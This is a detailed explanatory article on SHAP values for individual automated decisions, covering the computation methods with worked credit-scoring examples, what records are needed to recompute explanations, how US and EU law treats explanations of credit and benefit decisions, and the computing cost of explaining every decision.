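# SHAP explanations of individual automated decisions: how many decisions have one, and what it can and cannot show

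## How SHAP values are computed for one scored decision

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining one output of a predictive model. It compares the score the model gave one case with the score of a reference case or group of cases, then divides the difference among the model's inputs. Each input's share is its SHAP value. Lenders attach these values to loan decisions, and operators of fraud-detection and benefit-checking systems also use them, usually to show a reviewer or the affected person which inputs raised or lowered the score.

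Lundberg and Lee (2017) named the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Its formula comes from Lloyd Shapley, who published it in 1953 as a way to divide the joint winnings of a group of players. Lundberg and Lee list three methods before theirs that had applied the formula to models. They added new ways to estimate the values and a proof that, within a broad class of explanation methods, only Shapley's formula has a certain set of desirable properties.

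The demand for explanations comes from models that people cannot read. A traditional credit scorecard adds up points, and a clerk can see where the points came from. Many lenders now use gradient-boosted trees instead, which sum the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees. A lender in the United States that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and *SHAP in Practice*, an online textbook chapter on credit models, points out that this also applies to lenders with complex algorithms.

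An operator may compute SHAP values for every decision or only for some. The calculation for each decision is the same either way and starts from the score.

### From application to score to decision

A scoring system is software that gives each case a numerical score, then uses a cutoff and often other rules to make or recommend a decision. For a loan, the system turns the application form and credit file into inputs, such as the number of late payments or the share of the credit card limit in use. A model combines these inputs into a score. The system then compares the score with the cutoff, applies any other rules, and decides whether to approve the loan.

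Credit models often express the score in log-odds. If the probability of default is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% gives odds of 1 to 1 and log-odds of 0. Log-odds of 2 correspond to a probability of about 88%, and log-odds of −2 to about 12%. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a model can add and subtract contributions without producing a probability below 0% or above 100%.

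Here is an invented example, small enough to do by hand. A lender's model has two inputs. U is 1 if the applicant's card utilization is high and 0 otherwise, and D is 1 if the applicant has a past delinquency (a seriously late payment) and 0 otherwise. The score, in log-odds of default, is

−2 + 2U + D + UD

and the lender declines applications that score above 0.5. The UD term adds an extra point only when both problems are present. The applicant has U = D = 1 and scores 2, so the lender declines. For comparison, take a reference record with U = D = 0, which scores −2. The gap is 4, and SHAP divides those 4 points between U and D.

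### Averaging over orders

The calculation starts with the reference record and switches its inputs to the applicant's values one at a time. If U switches first, it adds 2 points (from −2 to 0), and D then adds another 2 (from 0 to 2). If D switches first, it adds only 1 point (from −2 to −1), and U then adds 3 (from −1 to 2).

The order matters because the extra point from the UD term is credited to whichever input switches last. Nothing in the model favors either order, so Shapley's solution is to average each input's contribution over every order.

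| Order | Change when U switches | Change when D switches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| U first | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| D first | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |

So U receives (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5 and D receives (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. Each gets its own points, 2 for U and 1 for D, plus half of the extra point.

For a model with M inputs, the general formula for the SHAP value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

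The sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of inputs in the group. The term v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The second bracket is the change in score when i switches to the applicant's value right after the inputs in S. The first bracket is a weight equal to the proportion of all M! orders in which the inputs in S, and no others, come before i (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022, *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*). With three inputs there are six orders. Input i comes first in two of them and last in two, so the empty group and the group of both other inputs have weight 1/3 each. Each of the other inputs is the only one before i in one order, so the two groups of one input have weight 1/6 each.

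Whether to split a joint effect evenly is partly a matter of taste. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) described to 34 online participants a patient whose disease risk rises from 20 to 80 because of a cough and a fever together, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. More participants chose an even split, which is also the SHAP answer, than any other division. The study used a small sample and one simple scenario, so it supports the convention in simple cases but not much beyond them.

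The SHAP values always sum to the gap between the applicant's score and the reference score:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M = applicant's score − reference score

This property is additivity. In every order the steps lead from the same start to the same end, so the steps of each order sum to the gap and their average does too. Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy, and other authors call it efficiency or completeness. (A different property also goes by the name additivity in game theory: the values for the sum of two models equal the sum of the values for each. Here that property is called linearity.)

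SHAP values are additive only on the scale used to calculate them. In the invented example, the applicant's probability of default is about 76 percentage points above the reference's. Repeating the calculation on probabilities gives U about 50 points and D about 27. U's share of the gap is then about 65%, against 62.5% on the log-odds scale. The difference is small here but can be larger in other cases, and there is no simple conversion between the scales. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) note in *Explainable AI for Trees* that Shapley values do not carry over exactly through a non-linear transformation such as the one from log-odds to probability. The SHAP software's documentation lists the model's "raw" output as the default for trees, which for a boosted-tree classifier usually means log-odds. A SHAP value of 2.5 on that scale is a difference of 2.5 in log-odds, not 2.5 percentage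 points of probability.

The cutoff of 0.5 appears nowhere in the calculation either, so SHAP values divide up the score and not the refusal itself.

### The reference, and two ways to fill in unknown inputs

The reference, called the baseline or background data in software, is the record or group of records that the calculation compares the case with. With a single record, as above, v(S) is the score of a hybrid that takes some inputs from the applicant and the others from the reference. With a group of records, v(S) is an average score, and the starting point is the group's average score. A different reference generally gives different SHAP values for the same applicant.

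When the reference is a group of records, there are two ways to fill in the inputs outside S, which the calculation treats as unknown. Interventional SHAP takes them from the reference records regardless of the known inputs, while conditional SHAP takes them from records that resemble the applicant on the known inputs. For example, if only the applicant's past delinquency is known, interventional SHAP draws utilization figures from everybody in the reference, and conditional SHAP draws them from people who also have a delinquency. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) notes that some authors say "marginal" for interventional and "observational" for conditional. "Interventional" refers to setting the numbers that go into the model, not to changing anything in the applicant's life.

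An invented example shows how much interventional and conditional SHAP can differ. Suppose the reference is now 100 past applicants. Fifty have neither problem, 20 have only high utilization, 10 have only a delinquency, and 20 have both. Their average score is −0.7. If only the delinquency is known, interventional SHAP fills in high utilization 40% of the time, because 40 of the 100 applicants have it. The average score is then 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = 0.2. Conditional SHAP uses only the 30 applicants with a delinquency, 20 of whom have high utilization, and the average is 1.0. Delinquency raises the average more in the conditional calculation because applicants with a delinquency are more likely to have high utilization.

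Conditional SHAP can even give credit to an input that the model never uses. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum consider a model whose output is its first input, with data in which the second input always equals the first. Both inputs are 0 half of the time and 1 the other half. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above the average. Interventional SHAP gives all of that 0.5 to the first input, while conditional SHAP gives 0.25 to each, because knowing the second input reveals the first.

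Janzing and colleagues see this as a flaw and argue for the interventional version. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) think the choice depends on the purpose, with interventional values suiting someone who wants to know how a particular lender's model works and conditional values suiting a scientist studying patterns in the data. A weakness of the interventional version is that the model may have to score combinations of inputs that could never occur. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* with a model that has three inputs, the third being the product of the other two. When values from different records are mixed, the third input no longer equals that product, and the model's scores for such combinations may be close to meaningless.

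Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional averages, found these hard to compute, and approximated them by assuming that the inputs are independent. Conditional and interventional SHAP values are the same under that assumption. Inputs in real credit data are rarely independent, and the approximation then gives interventional values.

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, a method from Lundberg and Lee's paper, works with any model that can be sent records and return scores. It builds hybrid records, scores them, and fits a linear regression to the scores. The regression has one yes-or-no variable for each input, which marks whether the hybrid has the applicant's value for that input. With the right weights on the hybrids, the regression coefficients equal the Shapley values.

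A hybrid that takes s of its M inputs from the applicant has weight (M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)], where C(M, s) is the number of possible groups of s inputs. The weight is infinite when s is 0 or M, so in practice the regression must match the reference score and the applicant's score exactly.

The two-input example, again with a single reference record, shows why this works. The coefficients for U and D must sum to the gap of 4 points. The two remaining hybrids have equal weights. Switching only U raises the score 2 points above the reference, and switching only D raises it 1 point. These increases total 3, so the least-squares fit splits the missing point equally, giving coefficients of 2.5 for U and 1.5 for D.

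KernelSHAP computes exact interventional SHAP values for the given reference if it scores every possible hybrid. But M inputs produce 2^M groups, and each group must be scored with every reference record. With 20 inputs and 100 reference records, that is 1,048,576 groups and about 105 million scores for one applicant. KernelSHAP therefore usually samples groups at random, so its result is an estimate that can change a little from run to run.

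Reducing the random error in sampling-based SHAP values takes computing time. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg and colleagues wanted to keep this error below 1% of the tenth-largest input effect for a kidney-disease model with 333 inputs. They put the processor time for sampling-based explanations in their experiments at almost two days. The computing time is often manageable for a single disputed decision, but it becomes a problem for someone who has to explain a whole portfolio.

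For a linear score, the interventional SHAP value of an input is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference average. A logistic regression scorecard is linear in log-odds, so a lender that uses one can get the values on that scale with almost no computation.

### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP is a family of methods that work only for decision trees and sums of trees. Lundberg, Erion and Lee introduced it in 2018, and *Explainable AI for Trees* developed it further in 2019. It uses the structure of the trees to avoid scoring hybrids one by one. Because SHAP values are linear and a boosted-tree score is a sum over trees, TreeSHAP can also explain each tree separately and add up the results.

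The interventional version compares the applicant with one reference record at a time. If the two records take different branches at a split in a tree, the method follows both; otherwise the split makes no difference. At each end point, or leaf, the method adds a positive amount to the inputs that must have the applicant's value for the path to reach that leaf, and a negative amount to those that must have the reference value. The size of each amount depends only on the leaf's score and the number of inputs of each kind on the path.

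The example can be written as a tree with four leaves, which score 2 (both problems), 0 (only U), −1 (only D) and −2 (neither). With two inputs, each leaf adds or subtracts half its score for each input. The leaf for both problems adds 1 to U and 1 to D. The leaf for neither is reached only when both inputs take their reference values, so it subtracts half of −2 from each, which also adds 1 to each. The only-U leaf scores 0 and adds nothing. The only-D leaf adds −0.5 to D and subtracts −0.5 from U, which raises U by 0.5. The totals are again 2.5 for U and 1.5 for D, after a single pass over the leaves.

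For a group of reference records, the method repeats this calculation for each record and averages the results. This gives exact interventional SHAP values for that reference group without random sampling. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of trees, leaves per tree and reference records, but does not double with each additional input.

The path-dependent version, the original from 2018, needs no reference records. At each split, it follows the applicant's branch if the input is known. If the input is unknown, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training records went each way. Lundberg and colleagues present this as a way to compute conditional SHAP. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), a later survey by Chen, Covert and colleagues, including Lundberg, says the method has no random error but calls it a biased estimate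 of conditional SHAP, because the branch counts in a tree only approximate the true conditional averages.

To illustrate the bias, suppose the 100 invented applicants are also the training records and the model is a single tree. The applicant still scores 2, which is 2.7 above the average of −0.7.

| Method | Average score if only U is known | Average score if only D is known | SHAP value of U | SHAP value of D |
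|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.55 | 1.15 |
| Conditional SHAP | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, tree splits on U first | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.75 | 0.95 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, tree splits on D first | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.15 | 1.55 |

The last two rows describe the same model, built as two trees that agree on every applicant's score and differ only in the order of their questions. But utilization gets the larger share in one row and delinquency in the other, and neither row matches conditional SHAP. All four rows sum to 2.7, so checking the sum would not show which calculation was used. A large ensemble has trees with many different orders, which may even out some of the difference, though this isn't guaranteed.

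The path-dependent version is fast. For a model with M inputs, a direct calculation goes through 2^M groups of inputs for every tree. The 2018 algorithm tracks all the groups at once as it moves down the tree, which replaces the factor 2^M with the square of the tree's depth. With 100 inputs and trees of depth 10, the factor falls from a 31-digit number to 100. Lundberg and colleagues reported that explaining a prediction from such a model with 1,000 trees took 0.08 seconds. Because the computing time does not depend on the number of reference records, this version also tends to be faster than the interventional one when the reference is large.

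True conditional SHAP values are still hard to compute because they require an estimate of how the unknown inputs are distributed given every possible group of known ones, and real data seldom contain enough matching records. The survey by Chen and colleagues gives the example of height. Hardly anyone is exactly 5.879 feet tall, so an average over people of that height may be based on a single person. Analysts therefore use another statistical model to estimate these distributions, and its errors affect the SHAP values.

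Software often offers both tree versions under one name. The SHAP documentation describes its tree method as exact "under several different possible assumptions about feature dependence", and the setting that selects the assumption defaults to "auto". With "auto", the software computes interventional values if the user supplies reference data and path-dependent values otherwise. The default has also changed over time. If a file records only that an operator "used TreeSHAP", an auditor therefore cannot tell what the SHAP values represent. The auditor would also need the setting, the software version, the output scale and, for interventional values, the reference records themselves.

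## Deciding what counts as a decision that has an explanation

A lender that calls its decisions "explained" may mean that every refused applicant received a letter with reasons, or only that an analyst could run the SHAP software on any case if somebody asked. Both uses of the word are defensible, but the first requires much more work, so anyone who counts explained decisions has to decide first what stage an explanation must reach to count.

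### Five stages and the evidence for each

For any single decision, the work can stop at one of five stages.

| Stage | Evidence that proves it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Computable: the operator could compute SHAP values on request | A test in which staff take that past decision, reproduce its score from the records and compute the values | A manual or contract stating that the system supports SHAP |
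| Computed: the operator ran the calculation | A log entry for a finished run, with the decision's identifier and the time | A log entry showing that a run started |
| Stored: the operator kept the values with the decision | The values themselves, found through the decision's identifier, with the reference score and the settings | A chart of average values for the whole portfolio |
| Turned into reasons: the operator derived wording from the values | The reasons for that case, and the rule that led from the values to the wording | A list of all the reasons the system is able to print |
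| Delivered: the reasons reached the person | A copy of the message and a record of its dispatch or delivery | A letter template, or a status field reading "notice generated" |

The claim that SHAP values can be computed for a decision needs the most care, because it can stop being true. An operator that could explain a decision in March may have deleted the old model by September. A successful test on recent decisions is therefore weak evidence about last year's, and an auditor should test old decisions as well as new ones. Testing a sample also gives only an estimate for the decisions outside it.

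The auditor can quickly check stored SHAP values by adding them to the reference score and comparing the total with the score on file. A mismatch beyond rounding means the values belong to another case, another model or another scale. A match is weaker evidence, since a wrong calculation can also produce the right total.

A decision can reach a later stage without passing through all the earlier ones. Some systems might compute the SHAP values, print the four largest as reasons and then discard the values. The applicant then has reasons derived from SHAP that nobody can check. A lender may also give an applicant reasons it selected without using SHAP. For each decision, a separate dated record of each stage is therefore safer than a single field for the highest stage reached.

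Whether an explanation has been delivered also depends on who counts as the recipient. A fraud investigator may see SHAP values on a screen while the customer whose payment the bank blocked sees nothing.

In US lending, Regulation B governs notices to applicants. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues it to implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in credit. Under the official comments in the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has given written notice once it delivers or mails the notice to the applicant's last known address. Proof of mailing is therefore enough for the regulation, but it doesn't show that anybody opened the letter or found the reasons useful. A letter that only tells the applicant of a right to ask for reasons is a notice, but it doesn't explain the decision.

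### What to keep so that someone can recompute the values

An operator that did not store SHAP values can still compute them later if it kept the right records. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use the term "decision–action lineage" for the auditable chain that runs from source data through a decision to its effects. For SHAP values, the chain needs at least:

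- the inputs as the model received them, after the system had filled in missing values and turned categories into numbers (the application form alone is not enough);
- the model version, meaning the exact file that produced the score, together with any step that converted its output to another scale;
- the reference, as a frozen copy of the records, because "a sample of recent applicants" will be a different sample next month;
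- the software settings, including the version of the SHAP software, the way it filled in unknown inputs, the output scale and, for KernelSHAP, the number of samples and the random seed (a number that makes a random draw repeatable);
- the original score, the cutoff and rules in force that day, and the part of the system that settled the case.

Most of this takes little space. The operator can keep one copy of the model, reference and settings for each version, and save only the version's identifier, the inputs and the outcome for each decision. The reference usually consists of other people's personal data, and if the operator has to delete those records, it can no longer recompute interventional values exactly. Path-dependent TreeSHAP avoids this problem because it needs no reference records.

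The invented lender from earlier shows what can happen when one of these records is missing. Its score is −2 + 2U + D + UD, where U stands for high card utilization and D for a past delinquency, and it declines applicants who score above 0.5. It declined an applicant who had both problems and scored 2. Some months later she asks why, and the lender, which stored no SHAP values, computes them now. By then it may have retrained the model, so that the score is −2 + U + 2D + UD, or she may have paid down her card. The analyst may also pick a different reference record, one with a past delinquency.

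| What the lender uses | Her score | Reference score | SHAP value of U | SHAP value of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything as it was on the day of the decision | 2 | −2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| The retrained model | 2 | −2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Her current credit file, with the card paid down | −1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| A reference record with a delinquency | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

The sum check detects the use of the current credit file, because the reference score and the SHAP values then add up to −1, while the score on file is 2. It does not detect the use of the retrained model or the other reference record, because the total is still 2 in both cases.

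The retrained model is the hardest of these to detect. Her score and the reference score stay the same, but delinquency becomes the larger factor, whereas utilization was the larger factor in the model used to refuse her. An analyst would notice only by comparing the model file with the version named in the decision record, for example by using a file fingerprint, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does.

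With her current credit file she would pass the cutoff, so the lender would be explaining an approval it never gave. Using the other reference record doesn't change her score, but it changes the starting point to −1. Delinquency then gets a SHAP value of zero because she and the reference record both have it, which is correct arithmetic for a different comparison.

*Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute in Austria in which a consumer could not get a mobile phone contract because of a negative credit score from Dun & Bradstreet. She later obtained a score indicating very good credit standing, but no clear account of how the company had calculated the first one. SHAP values for the later score would not have explained why the phone provider turned her down.

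### Decisions that the score did not make

A SHAP vector, the list of SHAP values for one case, explains only a score. If something other than the score determined the decision, the vector doesn't explain that decision, even if every value is correct.

A policy rule is the simplest example. Suppose the invented lender also refuses everybody with a bankruptcy in the past year, regardless of score. An applicant with low utilization and no delinquency scores −2, well below the cutoff, but the lender refuses him because of a recent bankruptcy. Compared with the 100 past applicants from the earlier example, whose average score was −0.7, his interventional SHAP values are −0.9 for utilization and −0.4 for delinquency. Both lower his estimated risk, so the file on this refusal would contain two points in his favor but not the bankruptcy.

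Under Regulation B's comments, a lender that refuses credit because of an automatic-denial factor, such as a bankruptcy or the applicant being a minor, must disclose that specific factor, which may not be an input to the model.

A similar problem arises when a lender scores an application first and then passes it to a loan officer. If the applicant fails the scoring, the CFPB comments require reasons from among the scored factors. If the applicant passes but the officer refuses, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the model used the same facts. If the score falls in a gray band, neither good enough to approve nor bad enough to refuse, and the officer refuses after a review, the reasons must come from both steps. SHAP values could supply the scored part of a gray-band explanation, but someone has to record the officer's reasons.

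A loan officer may also have seen the SHAP values before deciding. Those values show what was on the screen, but not what the officer gave weight to. They also don't show the officer's reasons for an override in the applicant's favor, where the file may contain a decision to lend alongside SHAP values that all point towards refusal.

Fallback models, the simpler models that take over when the main model cannot run, are easier to overlook. One might run because the credit bureau's server does not respond, for instance. If an overnight job then computes SHAP values for all of the day's cases, using the main model and data that arrived late, it explains scores that no one acted on in the fallback cases. The auditor can often find these cases by comparing the job's scores with those in the decision records, but a field naming the model that ran is more reliable, since two models can give the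 same score.

Lenders may also buy a score from a credit bureau and use it as one input among several. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that used such a score in an adverse decision to disclose it, along with up to four key factors that lowered it (five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them). According to the comments on Regulation B, these key factors do not count as the lender's reasons for refusing. They explain the bureau's score, and the lender may have refused because of something else. A SHAP vector for the lender's model gives the bureau score a single value but does not show which factors produced that score.

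Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish between a prediction, a recommendation, a decision and its execution, and a decision record can do the same. A workable rule is to count a decision as having a SHAP explanation only if the score determined it, alone or together with a rule or a person, and the SHAP values come from the model that produced that score. Where the score was only part of the basis, the record should mark the SHAP explanation as partial. A refusal under a policy rule can still have a good explanation, often a shorter one, but it should be counted separately.

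### Which decisions the law requires someone to explain

None of the laws below asks for SHAP. They differ in the decisions they cover, and in whether the person has to ask.

| Law | Decisions covered | When | What the person can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B, § 1002.9 (US) | Adverse action on credit | Usually within 30 days, either with reasons or with notice of the right to ask for them | Specific principal reasons |
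| General Data Protection Regulation, Articles 15 and 22 (EU) | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | On request, normally within a month | Meaningful information about the logic involved |
| Directive 2023/2225, Article 18(8) (EU) | Assessments of a consumer's creditworthiness that involve automated processing of personal data | On request, under national laws applicable from 20 November 2026 | A clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision |
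| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | Decisions based on certain high-risk systems, with significant effects that the person considers harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights | On request; start date open to argument | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

#### Regulation B and its recent changes

Regulation B defines "adverse action" more narrowly than the everyday meaning of an adverse decision. If a lender offers a smaller loan than the applicant wanted and the applicant accepts it, that is not adverse action. Approved applicants are entitled to notice but not to reasons, and receiving the credit card can serve as the notice.

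A lender has 30 days from a completed application to tell the applicant the outcome. If it refuses the application, it can give the reasons straight away or tell the applicant about the right to ask for them. The applicant then has 60 days to ask, and the lender has another 30 to answer. A lender that waits for requests may therefore compute SHAP values up to 120 days after the application was complete, when a new model may be in use. Businesses with gross revenues above $1 million get written reasons only if they ask for them in writing.

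The reasons must be specific and accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. Telling applicants that they missed the minimum score is not enough. The lender may not leave out a principal reason just because its connection with creditworthiness looks odd. According to the comments, there is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.

Under the comments, a lender may identify the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average. The average can be taken over all applicants or over those who scored at or just above the pass mark. The lender may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results. On a traditional scorecard, comparing points with the average gives the same numbers as interventional SHAP with the same group as the reference. But a boosted-tree model has no separate points for each factor,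 so it is harder to say what "substantially similar" means for that kind of model.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examined a procedure that a US bank proposed for choosing the reasons. The procedure ranks possible lists of reasons by their mean contribution in B-Shap, a version of Shapley values that uses a single baseline record. They concluded that the disclosure setting justifies some of the procedure's choices but does not settle others. The proposal shows that lenders are considering Shapley methods for this purpose, but it is not evidence that the regulation gives them priority over other methods.

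Regulation B changed in 2026, but not on this point. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule of April 22, covers unintentional discrimination, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* sharply criticizes the rule but lists adverse action notices and record retention among the parts it leaves untouched. According to the National Law Review's *ECOA’s Safe Harbor*, no court stayed the rule and it took effect on July 21. The lawsuits against it, including one from October described in Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments* (2026), challenge those amendments, not the notice requirements.

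A separate May 2026 rule removed denial reasons from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. Applicants still have a right to the reasons for a denial, but researchers will not be able to use that data to compare reasons across lenders.

The retention rule that survived, § 1002.12, requires lenders to keep consumer applications for 25 months, along with the information they used to evaluate them and the notices. It does not mention model files or SHAP references, so a lender could keep everything the list covers on a plain reading and still be unable to recompute a SHAP value.

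On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew two circulars that compliance staff often cite, 2022-03 and 2023-03 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). In the 2022 circular, the CFPB took the position that a lender must give specific reasons even when its algorithm is too complex to understand. In the 2023 circular, it warned lenders not to tick the nearest item on a sample form when that item doesn't reflect the actual reason. NCLC (2025) explains how consumer lawyers can still use withdrawn guidance in litigation. The withdrawal makes little practical difference to lenders, because the regulation and its comments still require specific reasons that match the factors actually scored, with no exception for complex models.

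#### European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person, and gives that person a right to information about the logic behind them. In December 2023, in case C-634/21 on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender or other third party draws strongly on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The Court rejected the argument, previously made by credit agencies, that they only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The agency may therefore owe an explanation, which a count of the lender's decisions alone would miss. The same reasoning might apply to a fraud or benefits score that staff almost always follow, though the Court was dealing with a credit agency.

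The Court decided the Austrian phone contract case, C-203/22, in February 2025. It held that the person must receive, in a concise and intelligible form, all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which the company used her data to reach the result. Trade secrecy is not an absolute defense. The Court also said that giving her a complex formula, or describing every step of the process, would not be enough.

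Bauer and colleagues think the Court had in mind a counterfactual explanation, one that lets the person learn what would have to change for a different result. SHAP values divide up the score the person received but don't directly show what would change the result, so an operator that relies on them alone may fall short of what the Court expects.

Article 18(8) of Directive 2023/2225, the EU's new consumer credit directive, covers more decisions. It applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data, so it still covers cases where a loan officer signs off at the end. Its wording doesn't require a refusal either, so approved borrowers can apparently ask for an explanation as well. The directive's introductory recitals include the main variables among the things to explain, and SHAP values could help with those. But the article describes a right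 to human intervention by the lender, so an automatically generated SHAP chart is unlikely to satisfy it by itself.

Górski (2026) goes further in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* and argues that the explanation should include a legal justification as well as a technical account. This is his interpretation, and the article does not expressly require a legal justification.

Article 86 of the AI Act lets affected people ask the deployer (the organization using the system) what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. A SHAP vector shows little about the system's role, because it leaves out the cutoff, the rules and the staff. The right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. That list includes systems that assess creditworthiness and eligibility for public benefits, but not those that detect financial fraud.

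The right also applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it. Górski concludes from this that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring, because Article 18(8) of the consumer credit directive covers it. His reading is sensible for ordinary consumer loans but weaker for home mortgages, which fall outside that directive. Benefit decisions also fall outside it, and Article 86 will probably matter most for them.

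The right's start date is less clear. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on July 27, 2026 and postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. Article 86 is among the Act's remedies, not those duties, which suggests that it has applied since the Act's general start date of August 2, 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and arguably no system is high-risk until the postponed rules apply. A benefits agency would do well to keep the records needed for recomputation now, since it may have to explain today's decisions under either reading. The postponement does not change the GDPR or the consumer credit directive, so it gives lenders no extra time for consumer loans.

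## Choosing which decisions get SHAP values

Operators choose which decisions get SHAP values, within the limits set by the laws above. An operator may write a selection rule into a policy or configuration file, or may simply run the software whenever a complaint arrives. Operators that leave some decisions out often cite cost, and the strength of that argument depends mostly on the type of model.

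### What it costs to explain every decision

For tree models, computing SHAP values is often fast enough that time is no reason to leave any decision out. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, trained a model of 100 boosted trees, each up to six splits deep, on a public fraud-detection dataset. On an ordinary processor, the SHAP package computed path-dependent values for 472,432 records in 151 seconds.

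Interventional values take longer because the package compares every case with every reference record. Nadel and Wettenstein estimated that the package would need 10 days with a reference of 118,108 records. If the time grows in proportion to the size of the reference, 100 records would take about 12 minutes. Nadel and Wettenstein also note that the package uses only the first 100 rows of a larger reference, so an operator who supplies 118,108 records may get quick results based on only 100 of them.

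Woodelf, the paper's own method, used the full reference dataset and finished in 12 seconds. At each leaf, all that matters about a reference record is which splits on the path it satisfies, and many records satisfy the same ones. Woodelf counts the records with each pattern of splits and calculates once per pattern. It may lose its speed advantage on very deep trees or small datasets.

Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu timed path-dependent values for larger models and found a faster way to compute them (*Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, 2026). A SHAP value is the expected effect of switching an input to the applicant's value when each other input is known with probability p, averaged over all p from 0 to 1. For a tree, this effect is a simple curve in p, and in their tests eight well-chosen values of p gave its average to within rounding error. Their code is due in the release after version 3.2.0 of XGBoost,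 a widely used library for boosted trees. The SHAP package calls XGBoost for these values, so its users can then get the speedup by upgrading XGBoost.

The table also includes a time for KernelSHAP from Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, who explained how neural networks classified photographs.

| Model and data | Method | Time per 1,000 cases | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trees, fraud data | Path-dependent TreeSHAP | 0.3 seconds | Nadel and Wettenstein |
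| Same model | Interventional TreeSHAP, full reference | About 30 minutes (estimate) | Nadel and Wettenstein |
| Same model | Woodelf, interventional, full reference | 0.03 seconds | Nadel and Wettenstein |
| 1,000 deep trees, census data on income | Path-dependent TreeSHAP | 7.8 seconds | Wettenstein and colleagues |
| Same model | Quadrature-TreeSHAP | 1.3 seconds | Wettenstein and colleagues |
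| 10,000 deep trees, images of clothing | Path-dependent TreeSHAP | 52 seconds | Wettenstein and colleagues |
| Neural network, photographs | KernelSHAP | 7.6 hours | Jethani and colleagues |

The first three rows are averages over the whole batch, and the machines differed, so only the large differences are informative. At 7.8 seconds per 1,000 cases, a lender that makes a million decisions a year would need a little over two hours to compute SHAP values for all of them.

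According to Nvidia's *Explainable AI for credit risk management*, a case study on the UK government's website, SHAP is too slow and expensive for credit portfolios without graphics processors (GPUs), which cut the time from days to minutes. Nvidia sells GPUs, and the case study gives no detailed timings. The fraud-data results suggest that a better algorithm on a normal processor is enough for a tree model of ordinary size.

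Computing time is a better reason to limit SHAP values to some decisions when the model is a neural network or combines different kinds of model, because the operator may have to use KernelSHAP. In the photograph test, KernelSHAP took about 27 seconds per image. A typical credit model is much smaller than a photograph classifier and would take less time, but a bank that screens payments all day might still find it too slow. If nobody needs the values at the moment of decision, the bank can compute them overnight from the stored inputs and the original model.

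Conditional SHAP takes a lot of computation even for trees. One approach trains a separate regression for each group of known inputs. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) avoids this repeated training by using TabPFN, a pretrained network that takes example data as input with each query. TabPFN performed best in most of the paper's tests, and in the others it was only slightly worse than the best method and ran in a fraction of the time.

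Storage is rarely a serious obstacle. The fraud model has 397 inputs, so at four bytes per value, the SHAP values for all 472,432 records take up about 750 megabytes. But interaction values, which also show the joint effect of each pair of inputs, would need about 150 gigabytes for the same records, even if the operator stored each pair only once.

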